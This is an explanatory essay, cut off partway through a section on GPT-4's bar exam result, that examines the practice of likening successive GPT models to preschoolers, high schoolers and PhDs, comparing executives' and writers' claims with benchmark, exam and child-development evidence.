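# Comparing language model generations to children, students and PhDs

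## What the comparison says and who has made it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, numbers each generation of its main models, and released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. People who build or follow these models often describe a generation by a human age or stage of education, calling one model a schoolchild and its successor a student. The best-known version of this comparison is in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on the coming decade of AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. He forecast that by the end of 2027, another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would probably lead to models that outperform people with PhDs.

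For each label he gave examples of what impressed people when the model was new. GPT-2 wrote a half-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes and, in the best of ten tries, a paragraph loosely related to the Civil War. It could sometimes answer simple factual questions. GPT-3 could do simple, useful tasks after being shown only a few examples in its input. It corrected grammar, used a made-up word in a new sentence, continued a story and wrote very basic code, and some businesses used it for marketing copy. He meant the original GPT-3, which he calls clunky, not the much improved GPT-3.5 that most people first used in ChatGPT. GPT-4 wrote and debugged fairly sophisticated programs and worked through difficult competition mathematics. It also scored above the vast majority of high schoolers on the SAT, the American college admission test, and on Advanced Placement exams, which cover college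 material.

Aschenbrenner called comparing AI capabilities with human intelligence "difficult and flawed" and the analogy "highly imperfect", but he still found it informative. He repeated the warning when discussing GPT-3, and added that GPT-4 was uneven, much better than smart high schoolers at some tasks and unable to do others.

### How the models learn, and how people score them

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the model is fed text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. This happens trillions of times. The model picks up whatever patterns help with prediction, without being given lessons in grammar or arithmetic.

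Language models learn patterns in a rough order as they grow, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described in a November 2024 interview (Fridman, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). A tiny network learns that a sentence needs a verb, an adjective and a noun, but is terrible at choosing words that make sense together. A slightly larger one can write sentences but fails at paragraphs. Still larger ones pick up rarer and more complex patterns.

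This reminds people of a child growing up, but the likeness probably does not go much deeper than the order of events. In early 2026 Amodei discussed the difference in the interview published as Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that humans never see trillions of words and that human brains do not start as blank slates. He guessed that training on text falls somewhere between human learning and human evolution. If he is right, there is no obvious age to assign to a half-trained or small model.

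Aschenbrenner measured the distance between generations in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of computation. One OOM is a tenfold increase, two are a hundredfold increase, and half of one is about a threefold increase. Using estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, he estimated that training GPT-4 took roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw computation as training GPT-2, or about 3.5 to 4 OOMs. He also counted better algorithms, adding one OOM for every tenfold reduction in the computation needed to reach the same performance, and estimated 1 to 2 OOMs of such gains over the same period. The total, 4.5 to 6 OOMs, is the growth in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms.

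He treated "unhobbling" as a separate kind of progress, which meant removing limits on how a model can use abilities it already has. For years people had models answer hard mathematics problems immediately, which is a bit like making a student blurt out the first thing that comes to mind. Letting the model write out its intermediate steps raised its scores a great deal. METR, which evaluates AI models, found an even clearer example on its own set of tasks that require a model to act over several steps. GPT-4 completed 5% of them after its initial training on text. The version that OpenAI released, after further training, completed 20%, and later improvements in training, tools and supporting software brought the same underlying model to nearly 40%. Anyone who gives GPT-4 an age therefore has to say which of these set-ups they mean.

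Scores like these come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which developers score and compare models. Sometimes people take the same test, and a model's score can then be matched to a human age. Psychologists call the age at which the average person gets a given result an age-equivalent score, and its best-known form is "mental age". Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a case that comes close. Around 2021, OpenAI's researchers gave a test of simple word problems to a group of children aged nine to twelve, who scored 60%. The company's model scored 55%, which delighted the researchers. A proper age-equivalent score would need a separate average for each year of age, and this group combines four years, so the result doesn't show that the model did arithmetic at the level of a ten-year-old.

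The labels in *Situational Awareness* are not age-equivalent scores even in this loose sense. Those for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are not based on any children's results. GPT-4 does have exam results, but the stage of education they suggest depends on the exam. Aschenbrenner reports that a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40% on MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school competitions, and that GPT-4 scored between 42.5% and 52.9% around the time of its release. So the model he likens to a high schooler did better than a doctoral student on a test of high-school mathematics. One student's score is not a norm, and without a norm, the choice of label is up to the person making the comparison.

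### Three versions side by side

Two other people have given widely reported versions. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave hers to about 200 people at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire on Saturday, 8 June 2024, according to *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024). Aschenbrenner had dated his text two days earlier. The comparison was probably already in use around OpenAI, where both had worked, though that is a guess.

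Mira Murati, then OpenAI's CTO, said that systems like GPT-3 were "maybe toddler-level intelligence", that systems like GPT-4 were more like a smart high schooler, and that she expected "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks" in the next couple of years. Digital Trends reported this under the headline *GPT-5 will have ‘Ph.D.-level’ intelligence*, which omits "for specific tasks" and names GPT-5, although her quoted sentence does not. When pressed for a date, she said "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*.

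Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the other version of the comparison in August 2025, in a briefing before the launch of GPT-5. The BBC covered the briefing in *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

| | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Murati, June 2024 | Altman, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | preschooler | no label | no label |
| GPT-3 (2020) | elementary schooler | "maybe toddler-level" | high school student |
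| GPT-4 (2023) | smart high schooler | smart high schooler | college student |
| What comes next | models that outperform PhDs and the best experts, by the end of 2027 | PhD intelligence "for specific tasks", in about a year and a half | GPT-5 (2025): PhD-level expert "in any topic" |
| What the speaker described | what impressed people, later "intelligence" | "intelligence" | what a conversation feels like |

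GPT-3, released in 2020, is a toddler in one column and a high school student in another. That is a large disagreement about GPT-3, and the disagreement about the pace of progress is larger. If a toddler is two, an elementary schooler eight, a high schooler about seventeen and a college student twenty, then the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about fifteen years in Murati's comparison, nine in Aschenbrenner's and three in Altman's. These differences don't come from new test results. Altman may have been thinking of GPT-3.5, or he may have remembered GPT-3 as better than it was. He was also introducing a new product, and because his series ended in a doctorate, it had few stages left for the earlier models.

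### Other versions, and the models of 2026

Amodei has used the comparison more than once, and he ties it to years rather than to OpenAI's model numbers. In the November 2024 interview with Fridman, he said that models were starting to reach PhD level, after being at undergraduate level the year before and high school level the year before that. He added that "you can quibble with what tasks and for what", but still used the sequence as a reason to expect very powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. His evidence for PhD level was narrower than the label. He cited graduate-level results in mathematics, physics and biology, and a rise from 3 or 4% to about 50% in ten months on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software engineering tasks.

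In an essay on his own website, Amodei also wrote that spending ten times as much on training "may correspond to the difference between an undergraduate and PhD skill level", a gap of about five or six years. In the other account, it took 4.5 to 6 OOMs to get from GPT-2 as a preschooler to a high schooler, which is thirteen years of childhood, or two or three years per OOM. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because his figure is in dollars and the other is in effective compute, but a year of schooling is not a fixed unit in either. By early 2026, Amodei was telling Patel that models were "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff" and, in code, going beyond that. He called the frontier "a little bit uneven".

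Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, was less careful. He said in July 2025 that the latest Grok was "better than PhD level in everything", which the BBC reported alongside Altman's remark. In 2024, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a prediction that is easier to check. According to The Decoder, he expected the next generation of models to pass PhD qualifying exams, which doctoral students take before starting their dissertations.

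Formal education ends with the PhD, which has since become a difficulty for the comparison. At a summit in Delhi in October 2026, the former CIA director David Petraeus said that Anthropic's leaders had described the models of summer 2025 to him as equal to a good PhD student and told him to expect a great PhD within nine months. He said this came true in the spring, and he expected the level of "a great Nobel laureate" by the end of the year, as NDTV Profit's *Nobel Laureate-Level AI Model By December?* (2026) reports. He named no discipline and no benchmark, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Forecasts Nobel-Level Large Language Models by End of 2026* (2026). It is hard to see what benchmark he could have named, because a Nobel Prize rewards a particular discovery, often decades later, and no exam separates laureates from other scientists.

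Altman has moved in the same direction. The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) reported his new comparison on 2 November 2026. A Bulgarian article, Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, gives the remark more fully. Altman said at a conference in Abu Dhabi that at the start of the year AI was in most cases not as smart as the best scientists, and that now in most cases it is smarter. The article notes that he offered no concrete evidence. A month later, at an Amazon conference, he described OpenAI's next models without reference to any human stage, saying they would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

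Some of his colleagues had already dropped the human stages. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that people might look back on the model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that can learn and reason as people do. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, titled his own post on the model "An Alien Mind" and wrote that AI can only simulate facets of human behaviour. If he is right, comparing the model to a person of a particular age never made much sense.

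The version in Mint is more modest and better supported because it keeps to mathematics. It starts with the nine-to-twelve-year-olds, then moves to the 700 out of 800 that OpenAI's top model scored on the SAT mathematics section in 2023. The next steps are high-school competitions and, by autumn 2026, open research problems. For at least the early steps, readers can look up how people did on the same questions.

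### Three things the comparison can mean

A columnist for Dartmouth's student newspaper, The Dartmouth (2024), wished the moderator of Murati's talk had asked her what "PhD-level intelligence" means. People use the age comparison to mean at least three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Sometimes the comparison is a claim about output, that the text would be impressive if a person of that age had written it. One could test this by mixing a model's essays with pupils' essays and asking teachers to mark them blind. A good result would support conclusions only about essays. It would not even show that the model matched a typical pupil, since what impresses us from a preschooler is more than most preschoolers can do.

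Sometimes the comparison means that the model has the general mental ability of a person that age. This is a much stronger claim, because it covers tasks that nobody has tried yet. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest, so inferring from one task how a person will do on others works tolerably well. Researchers have to test language models widely to find out whether the same inference works for them.

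Sometimes the comparison is a claim that the model could do the person's work. A high schooler can hold a summer job and learn its routines over several weeks, and someone with a PhD has carried a research project through years of dead ends. A model that answers even hard questions well may not be able to do either.

Aschenbrenner first compares the models by their output, describing GPT-2's better paragraphs and correct answers as "what would have been impressive for a preschooler". He words the GPT-3 comparison almost identically, with an added "perhaps". But he says that GPT-4 itself "can think and reason" and that its "raw intelligence is (mostly) there". In his forecast, he calls the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an "intelligence gap" and predicts that the field will cover it again. In the next chapter, he uses the preschooler-to-high-schooler jump to describe how far automated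 research might take AI beyond expert researchers. He already refers to "abilities" in the summary at the start of the first chapter, so readers who begin there may not notice that the examples were about what people found impressive.

His argument for moving from output to ability is unhobbling. He thinks GPT-4's failures come mostly from obvious limits on how people use it, and that removing those limits will let the underlying intelligence show. The rise from 5% to nearly 40% that METR measured with one underlying model is real evidence for this. But if a model cannot do something a high schooler finds easy, one can always blame a limit that nobody has removed yet, so no result would count against the high-schooler label. The argument also does little to support the lower stages, where the case for "preschooler" is still that some of GPT-2's sentences were surprisingly good.

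He is more careful about whether an able model can do a job. GPT-4, he says, has the raw smarts for a decent share of many people's jobs, but it is like a new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents. He expects further unhobbling to produce something like a remote worker, but admits that it might not go far enough, in which case the result would be "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". He is less cautious when he jokes that AI progress runs at three times the pace of child development, and that "your 3x-speed-child" has just finished high school and will soon be taking your job.

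The other speakers divide along the same lines. Altman's 2025 version is openly about output: GPT-3 "sort of felt to me like talking to a high school student". Murati said "intelligence", but she limited it to intelligence "for specific tasks", which is closer to what most people would call a skill. Petraeus was talking about work, since he went on to describe AI agents serving as military staff officers. Dir.bg recalls that critics mocked OpenAI's presentation of GPT-5 as a model of PhD-level intelligence because the system's real capabilities fell short of that label. They were objecting to a claim about ability, while Altman's own sentence at the launch was about how it "feels" to talk to the model.

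## GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-3 as an elementary schooler

Unlike a preschooler, GPT-2 learned everything it knew from text. According to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI collected this text by following links posted on Reddit, a discussion site, and keeping pages whose links had earned at least three points from other users. It left out Wikipedia because so many tests draw on it. The resulting collection had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 itself, the largest of four versions, had about 1.5 billion weights.

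They then tried the model on tasks that nobody had trained it to do. On a test of answering a series of questions about a passage, it scored 55 on a measure of how far the words of an answer overlap with the right one, where people score about 89. Many of its answers came from simple tricks, such as replying to a "who" question with a name from the passage. On short factual questions it gave the exact answer 4.1% of the time, though the test was harder than that score suggests. According to a footnote, Alec Radford, who had thought he was good at trivia, got 14 out of 100 right under the same conditions, after an initial count of 17.

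GPT-2's summaries of news articles were worse. Radford and colleagues scored them by the wording they shared with reference summaries. GPT-2 got 21.4, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article and 31.6 for the article's first three sentences. It also muddled details, such as how many cars had crashed. The researchers thought its performance on tasks like these was "still far from use-able".

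Aschenbrenner himself cites the three random sentences, next to the Civil War paragraph, which was the best of ten tries and so doesn't show how well GPT-2 usually wrote. His other example is the list GPT-2 gave when Janelle Shane, who writes about AI, asked for its ten favourite animals. The list included a cockatiel with scales, and its entries were numbered from one to five, then from three to five again.

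### What a four-year-old can do

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes checklists of what most children can do by a given birthday. By four, a child speaks in sentences of four or more words and can say what a coat is for. By five, she can count to ten and tell a story with at least two events. On language alone, the preschooler label is too low for GPT-2, because its unicorn story is far beyond this in vocabulary and grammar, and a preschooler couldn't write it down at all.

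The preschooler comparison overrates GPT-2's counting. A child learning to count usually gets the first few numbers right every time and makes mistakes later in the sequence, where she hasn't memorised it yet. GPT-2's training data must have included a huge number of correctly numbered lists, yet it still lost its place within the first ten numbers. Counting also means knowing that the last number you say tells you how many things there are, which many children grasp at around four. GPT-2's list was supposed to have ten animals but had eight.

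Young children are also very good at picking up words. In a 1978 experiment, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had a nursery-school teacher ask children for "the chromium tray, not the red one". The tray was olive green, and the children had not heard "chromium" used for a colour. Weeks later, many of them still remembered something about the word, such as that it named a colour. Nobody gave GPT-2 this test, but it could not have retained the word from one conversation to the next, because its weights stayed fixed after training.

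### GPT-3 and sums

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it mostly by few-shot prompting in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In this method, researchers write worked examples into the model's input, typically 10 to 100, and put a new question at the end. The model continues the text, and if it has picked up the pattern, the continuation is the answer. Its weights do not change. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only an instruction, such as a request to add two numbers.

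The table gives the percentage of 2,000 random problems of each kind that GPT-3 answered exactly right. *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists the figures side by side.

| Task | Instruction only | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 77 | 100 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 58 | 99 |
| 3-digit addition | 34 | 80 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 48 | 94 |
| 4-digit addition | 4 | 26 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 8 | 27 |
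| 5-digit addition | under 1 | 9 |
| 5-digit subtraction | under 1 | 10 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 20 | 29 |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers | 10 | 21 |

The Common Core, the school standards that most American states adopted, expects pupils to add and subtract fluently within 100 by the end of second grade and within 1,000 by the end of third, when they are about nine. GPT-3 roughly meets these standards when given multiple worked examples, but fails the second-grade one when given only an instruction. Brown and colleagues wrote that giving one example, or sometimes none, seems the fairest way to compare the model with people, so the comparison to a schoolchild relies on results from a setting they considered less fair.

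GPT-3's scores also fall off differently from a child's. A pupil who has learned to carry can add five-digit numbers with the same method, though more slowly and with a few more mistakes. GPT-3's accuracy fell from 80% to 26% when the numbers grew by one digit. It also did better at three-digit subtraction than at three-digit addition, when most teachers would expect the reverse.

GPT-3 probably had part of a procedure for arithmetic and relied on familiarity for the rest. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. They also noticed that it often forgot to carry the one, which they took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. But *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on what these models do, cites evidence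 that their arithmetic is much better on numbers that appear often in text. Models also read long numbers in chunks that split the digits at unpredictable places.

The chunks turned out to matter a great deal. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a GPT-2 model that was trained further to do sums on numbers broken into single digits. It did very well on four- and five-digit addition and subtraction, where GPT-3 did badly, so with the right practice the "preschooler" had overtaken the "elementary schooler" on these sums. Multiplication remained hard. These scores are now out of date. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how models process digits, the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 got 100% on simple addition and subtraction without any extra training in arithmetic, though it has less than a twentieth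 of GPT-3's weights.

### Word problems

The word problems on which OpenAI's model scored 55% and a small group of children scored 60% come from GSM8K, a benchmark that Karl Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021 in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 8,500 problems, each taking two to eight steps of ordinary arithmetic. A typical problem might ask how much money someone has left after buying several things at different prices.

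GPT-3 reached 55% only with further training and a second model to choose among its answers. Cobbe and colleagues first trained it on about 7,500 of the problems with written solutions, after which it solved around a third of the test set. They then trained the second model to judge whether a solution was correct. For each problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the second picked the one it rated highest. The children in the comparison just sat the test, and a child who had practised 7,500 problems and handed in 100 attempts at each question, with an assistant to choose among them, would also have done better than her classmates.

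GPT-3's successes on word problems were fragile too. *Language Model Behavior* reviews studies which found that models of this period could change their answers after a slight rewording, whether or not it changed the solution, and that GPT-3 did worse when a problem contained an irrelevant fact. Children also make mistakes when given irrelevant facts, so this weakness alone doesn't distinguish GPT-3 from a child. The newest models solve nearly all of GSM8K, and developers have mostly moved on to harder tests.

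### Where GPT-3 was no elementary schooler

Based on arithmetic alone, "elementary schooler" would be a fair guess for GPT-3, but other results in the same 2020 paper suggest quite different ages.

Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 write articles of about 200 words from 25 news headlines and subtitles, then asked around 80 Americans to tell them from real ones. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% when the articles came from a deliberately bad model. Accuracy was also 52% for articles of about 500 words. Nearly everybody mistook one generated article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, for a real one. Eight-year-olds don't write news that adults can't tell from a reporter's. GPT-3's articles did contain factual errors, because the model was given only the headline and subtitle, but readers mostly missed them.

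GPT-3 also answered 374 analogy questions of a type the SAT used before 2005, such as "audacious is to boldness as sanctimonious is to hypocrisy". It got 65% right with worked examples and 54% without. The average college applicant got 57%, and random guessing gives 20%. GPT-3 was therefore about as good as a college applicant at these analogies, though it could not reliably add four-digit numbers.

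Yet when the researchers spelled common words backwards and asked for the originals, GPT-3 got fewer than one in 200 right, even after worked examples. A second-grader with a pencil can turn "stcejbo" into "objects". The reason is again that GPT-3 receives text as tokens, which are mostly whole words or large parts of words, rather than as the individual letters the child sees.

The tests of grammar and new words also produced a mixture of adult and childish results. GPT-3 corrected "The patient was died" to "The patient died", but when it corrected a clumsy sentence about renting a house cheap, it dropped the word "cheap" and changed the meaning. Given a definition of "to screeg" as swinging a sword at something, it wrote that "we screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went out for ice cream. Brown and colleagues found all the new-word examples at least plausible, but there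 were only a handful and they reported no score. They compared the task to the kind of word learning that Carey and Bartlett studied. However, the children who learned "chromium" in that study were given no definition, and had to work out from a tray and one remark that the word referred to a colour.

### The same analogies for children and models

Claire Stevenson, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and her colleagues have come closest to properly testing the elementary-school label, by giving schoolchildren and models the same questions.

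*Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2025) compares eight models with 14,006 Dutch children aged seven to twelve, using the children's answers to 872 verbal analogies in an online learning program. One example is "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to...?". An adult works out that the relation is where the animal is kept and says "chicken coop", while young children often go by association and say "egg". The models did as well as the children or better. An earlier version of the study (Stevenson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2023) included GPT-3 and put it slightly above the level of the eleven-year-olds. When the researchers adjusted for answers that a model could reach by association alone, each model's level dropped by one or two years.

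This is much better evidence than anything in *Situational Awareness*, and it puts GPT-3 at the top of elementary school. It also raises the question of whether the models got there the way eleven-year-olds do, or the way a four-year-old gets to "egg", but with a much larger stock of associations.

One way to find out is to change the material but keep the reasoning the same. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) did this with letter puzzles in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* For example, if "a b" changes to "a c", what does "g h" change to? Most people say "g i", because the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet. Other puzzles moved a letter two places, moved it back one place, or doubled it. The same five puzzles were given in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet, and an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols that started with an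 asterisk and an "at" sign. Everyone saw the relevant alphabet in order before starting.

The participants were 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine from one Montessori school in the Netherlands. Stevenson and colleagues read the children the instructions aloud and called the unfamiliar alphabets "secret code". They ran each of four models about 55 times on slightly shifted versions of the puzzles. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

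| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children aged 7 to 9 | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did about as well as the adults in the Latin alphabet but worse than the eight-year-olds in the symbol alphabet. The children's scores did not change, although both secret codes were new to all of them. So the age one would give GPT-4o depends on whether the puzzle uses letters.

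Stevenson and colleagues looked for the reason by testing each rule separately. All the models could double a symbol, which doesn't require knowing the alphabet. They had trouble going back one place or forward two places in the symbol list, even though they were given the list. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a working concept of an alphabet as an ordered list that they could apply to a new set of characters. Every model sometimes answered "g c", copying the "c" from the example, which no adult or child did. Children's wrong answers were often far off. For example, three children answered a four-letter puzzle with "m m".

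This evidence is limited because it comes from one school, with about forty children. The models' input included a worked example that the children did not get, but the researchers also limited each answer to ten tokens, so the models had no room to write out the alphabet and count along it. People who believe in unhobbling could blame that limit for some of the gap, and they have some evidence. According to the paper, a separate group had found that GPT-4 could handle unfamiliar alphabets if it wrote and ran a short program to look up the positions. Eight-year-olds don't need a program, but the result suggests that part of the gap came from how people used the models. The four models are also old by now, and the larger versions did clearly better than the smaller ones on the symbols, so I don't expect these scores to have lasted.

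### How much each one hears and reads

A child who hears ten to twenty thousand words a day has heard something like 15 to 30 million by her fourth birthday. GPT-2 couldn't number a list, even though its 40 gigabytes of training text contained about 7 billion words, which is a few hundred times as many by this rough estimate.

For later models the gap is much larger. Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that large models receive ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as children do. He suggested that children might need so much less because they may start out with some concepts, they see and touch the things people talk about, and the people talking to them respond to what they say. Nobody knows how much each of these contributes.

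The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, tests what models can learn from a more childlike amount of text. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track, and the organisers test its grammar and other language skills. In the 2023 round, the winning models beat some models that had trained on trillions of words, which suggests that so much text is not strictly necessary for learning grammar. Many entrants also tried giving the model simple text first and harder text later, as adults do with children, but this mostly didn't help. In 2024 the organisers found that entries which used more computation tended to score higher, so a model trained on only as much text as a child encounters may still have to process it far more intensively. The 2024 entrants could also train on pictures along with the text, but none of those entries beat the organisers' baseline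 models.

### Do models learn in the same order?

Children pick up grammar in a fairly regular order, with simple sentences before questions and questions before relative clauses ("the girl that the dog chased"). Linnea Evanson, Yair Lakretz and Jean-Rémi King tested whether GPT-2 does the same, in *Language acquisition: do children and language models follow similar learning stages?* (2023). They trained 48 GPT-2 models from scratch and gave each one 96 small tests of grammar and meaning throughout training. They compared the results with the speech of 54 children between eighteen months and six years old.

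The models learned skills in a consistent order across training runs, and some but not all of the stages matched the children's. They also learned all the skills in parallel, so the ones they mastered last were already improving in the first steps of training. This mildly supports Amodei's picture of a network that learns sentences before paragraphs. It doesn't support assigning a model an age, because a model can learn one skill early and another late compared with children.

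Models also learn some things suddenly. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before the change, the models made little use of earlier text in their input to predict what came later, and afterward they used it much more. The change coincided with the appearance of a small mechanism that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it last time. Few-shot prompting seems to depend partly on mechanisms like this one. If so, the ability that made GPT-3 look like a quick pupil appears in a model only after about a hundred times as many words as a preschooler has heard.

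### A preschooler learns

Critics of *Situational Awareness* have objected that the comparison leaves out the most important thing about preschoolers, how well they learn. A four-year-old cannot do much yet, but she can learn to use a new tool, find her way around a new group of children and pick up a second language, often in the same month and without planned lessons. GPT-2 could do none of this after its training ended. GPT-3 was also a new network that OpenAI trained from random weights on more text, rather than a continuation of GPT-2.

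GPT-3's few-shot prompting looks like a partial answer, since the model gets better at a task when it is given examples. When Brown and colleagues scattered punctuation through a word and asked for the original, GPT-3 managed 8% from an instruction alone, 45% after one example and 67% after many. They thought it was learning the task on the spot, because such puzzles are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. But they left open, for few-shot prompting in general, whether a model learns something new from the examples or only recognises a pattern it learned in training. Even if it does learn something new, that learning is lost once the examples are no longer in the input, whereas the children who heard "chromium" remembered the word.

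Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, studies how children learn about cause and effect. In *Transmission versus truth, imitation versus innovation* (2023), she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy compare large models to writing, print and libraries, which are very good at passing on what people have already found out. Children also pass on knowledge by imitating, but they discover new things by experimenting too. On this view, it is a mistake to ask what age of child a model resembles.

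They tested the idea with problems about everyday objects. In one, you have to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base that you can trace. Children aged three to seven and adults mostly chose the teapot. The models did nearly as well as people at judging which objects belong together, but less well at choosing the useful one, where GPT-4 came closest. GPT-4's result counts against a strong version of the argument. If text alone could get it most of the way to human performance, the difference between imitation and innovation may be one of degree, at least for puzzles that can be put into words. Models have done worse on tests that use pictures.

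The reply on Aschenbrenner's behalf is that he labelled GPT-2 and GPT-3 by their output, and for those two the learning objection misses.

The reply does not apply to the top of Aschenbrenner's scale, where he expects automated researchers to learn from one another's work and build up long experience. A preschooler moves from the bottom of that scale to the top by learning, but neither GPT-2's results nor GPT-3's showed that the models could do the same.

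## GPT-4 as a smart high schooler

The label for GPT-4 is better supported than the two earlier ones, because GPT-4 took exams that high schoolers take. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the model's scores on more than thirty exams and contests, and Aschenbrenner charts them in his essay. The table shows a selection, with GPT-3.5's percentiles for comparison.

| Exam | GPT-4's score | GPT-4's percentile | GPT-3.5's percentile |
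|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading and writing | 710 of 800 | 93rd | 87th |
| SAT mathematics | 700 of 800 | 89th | 70th |
| AP Biology | 5 of 5 | 85th–100th | 62nd–85th |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 | 43rd–59th | 0–7th |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (mathematics contest) | 30 of 150 | 6th–12th | 10th–19th |
| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 60 of 150 | 45th–66th | 4th–8th |
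| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 87 of 150 | 99th–100th | 31st–33rd |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating of 392 | below 5th | below 5th |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 | about 90th | about 10th |

On fifteen Advanced Placement (AP) exams, GPT-4 got the top grade of 5 in nine, a 4 in four, and a 2 in both English exams. A high schooler with those grades would have a wide choice of universities, though the English grades might count against her.

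GPT-4's results on mathematics contests fit the label badly. It did worse on the AMC 10, which is for students in tenth grade or below, than on the AMC 12, which is for students up to twelfth grade. It got 5 of the 25 questions on the AMC 10 right, the average for random guessing among five options. The contest gives 1.5 points for each question left blank, so an empty paper would have scored 37.5, compared with GPT-4's 30. GPT-4 also did badly at programming, solving nothing in about half of its simulated Codeforces contests even though OpenAI gave it ten attempts at each problem.

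### From a score to a percentile

A percentile is the share of human test-takers who scored below a given result. To calculate GPT-4's percentiles, OpenAI used recent official exam papers or bought practice papers, put worked examples of similar multiple-choice questions into the model's input, and ran each final paper once. One or two contractors experienced in marking such work graded the formal essays. OpenAI then converted the marks to each exam's own scale and looked up the result in the latest published distribution of scores.

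The AP percentiles are ranges because many students get the same grade. In biology, 15% of students got a 5, so GPT-4's 5 puts it somewhere in the top 15%.

Each percentile also depends on who takes the exam. SAT takers are mostly college-bound teenagers, and AP students have usually spent a year on a college-level course in the subject. GPT-4 got a 4 in both calculus and chemistry, which put it near the middle of the calculus students but above at least 71% of the chemistry students, because the calculus exam attracts stronger candidates. Most high schoolers never take AP Biology, so Aschenbrenner's claim that GPT-4 beat the vast majority of them is, if anything, an understatement for that subject. GPT-4 was also tested on fifteen AP exams, in subjects including art history, physics and economics. No ordinary student takes that many, and GPT-4's breadth of knowledge was already well beyond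 that of a smart high schooler.

### The bar exam

The best-known result is from the bar exam, which American law graduates have to pass before they can practise. Half of its 400 points are for multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 got 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, 298 in total. OpenAI put this in the top 10% of test-takers.

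In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) tried to find out where that percentile came from. OpenAI had cited sources for its other percentiles but not this one, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Daniel Katz and colleagues, who ran the exam for OpenAI, wrote in a footnote that they had used a chart from a recent sitting. The nearest match Martínez found was a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

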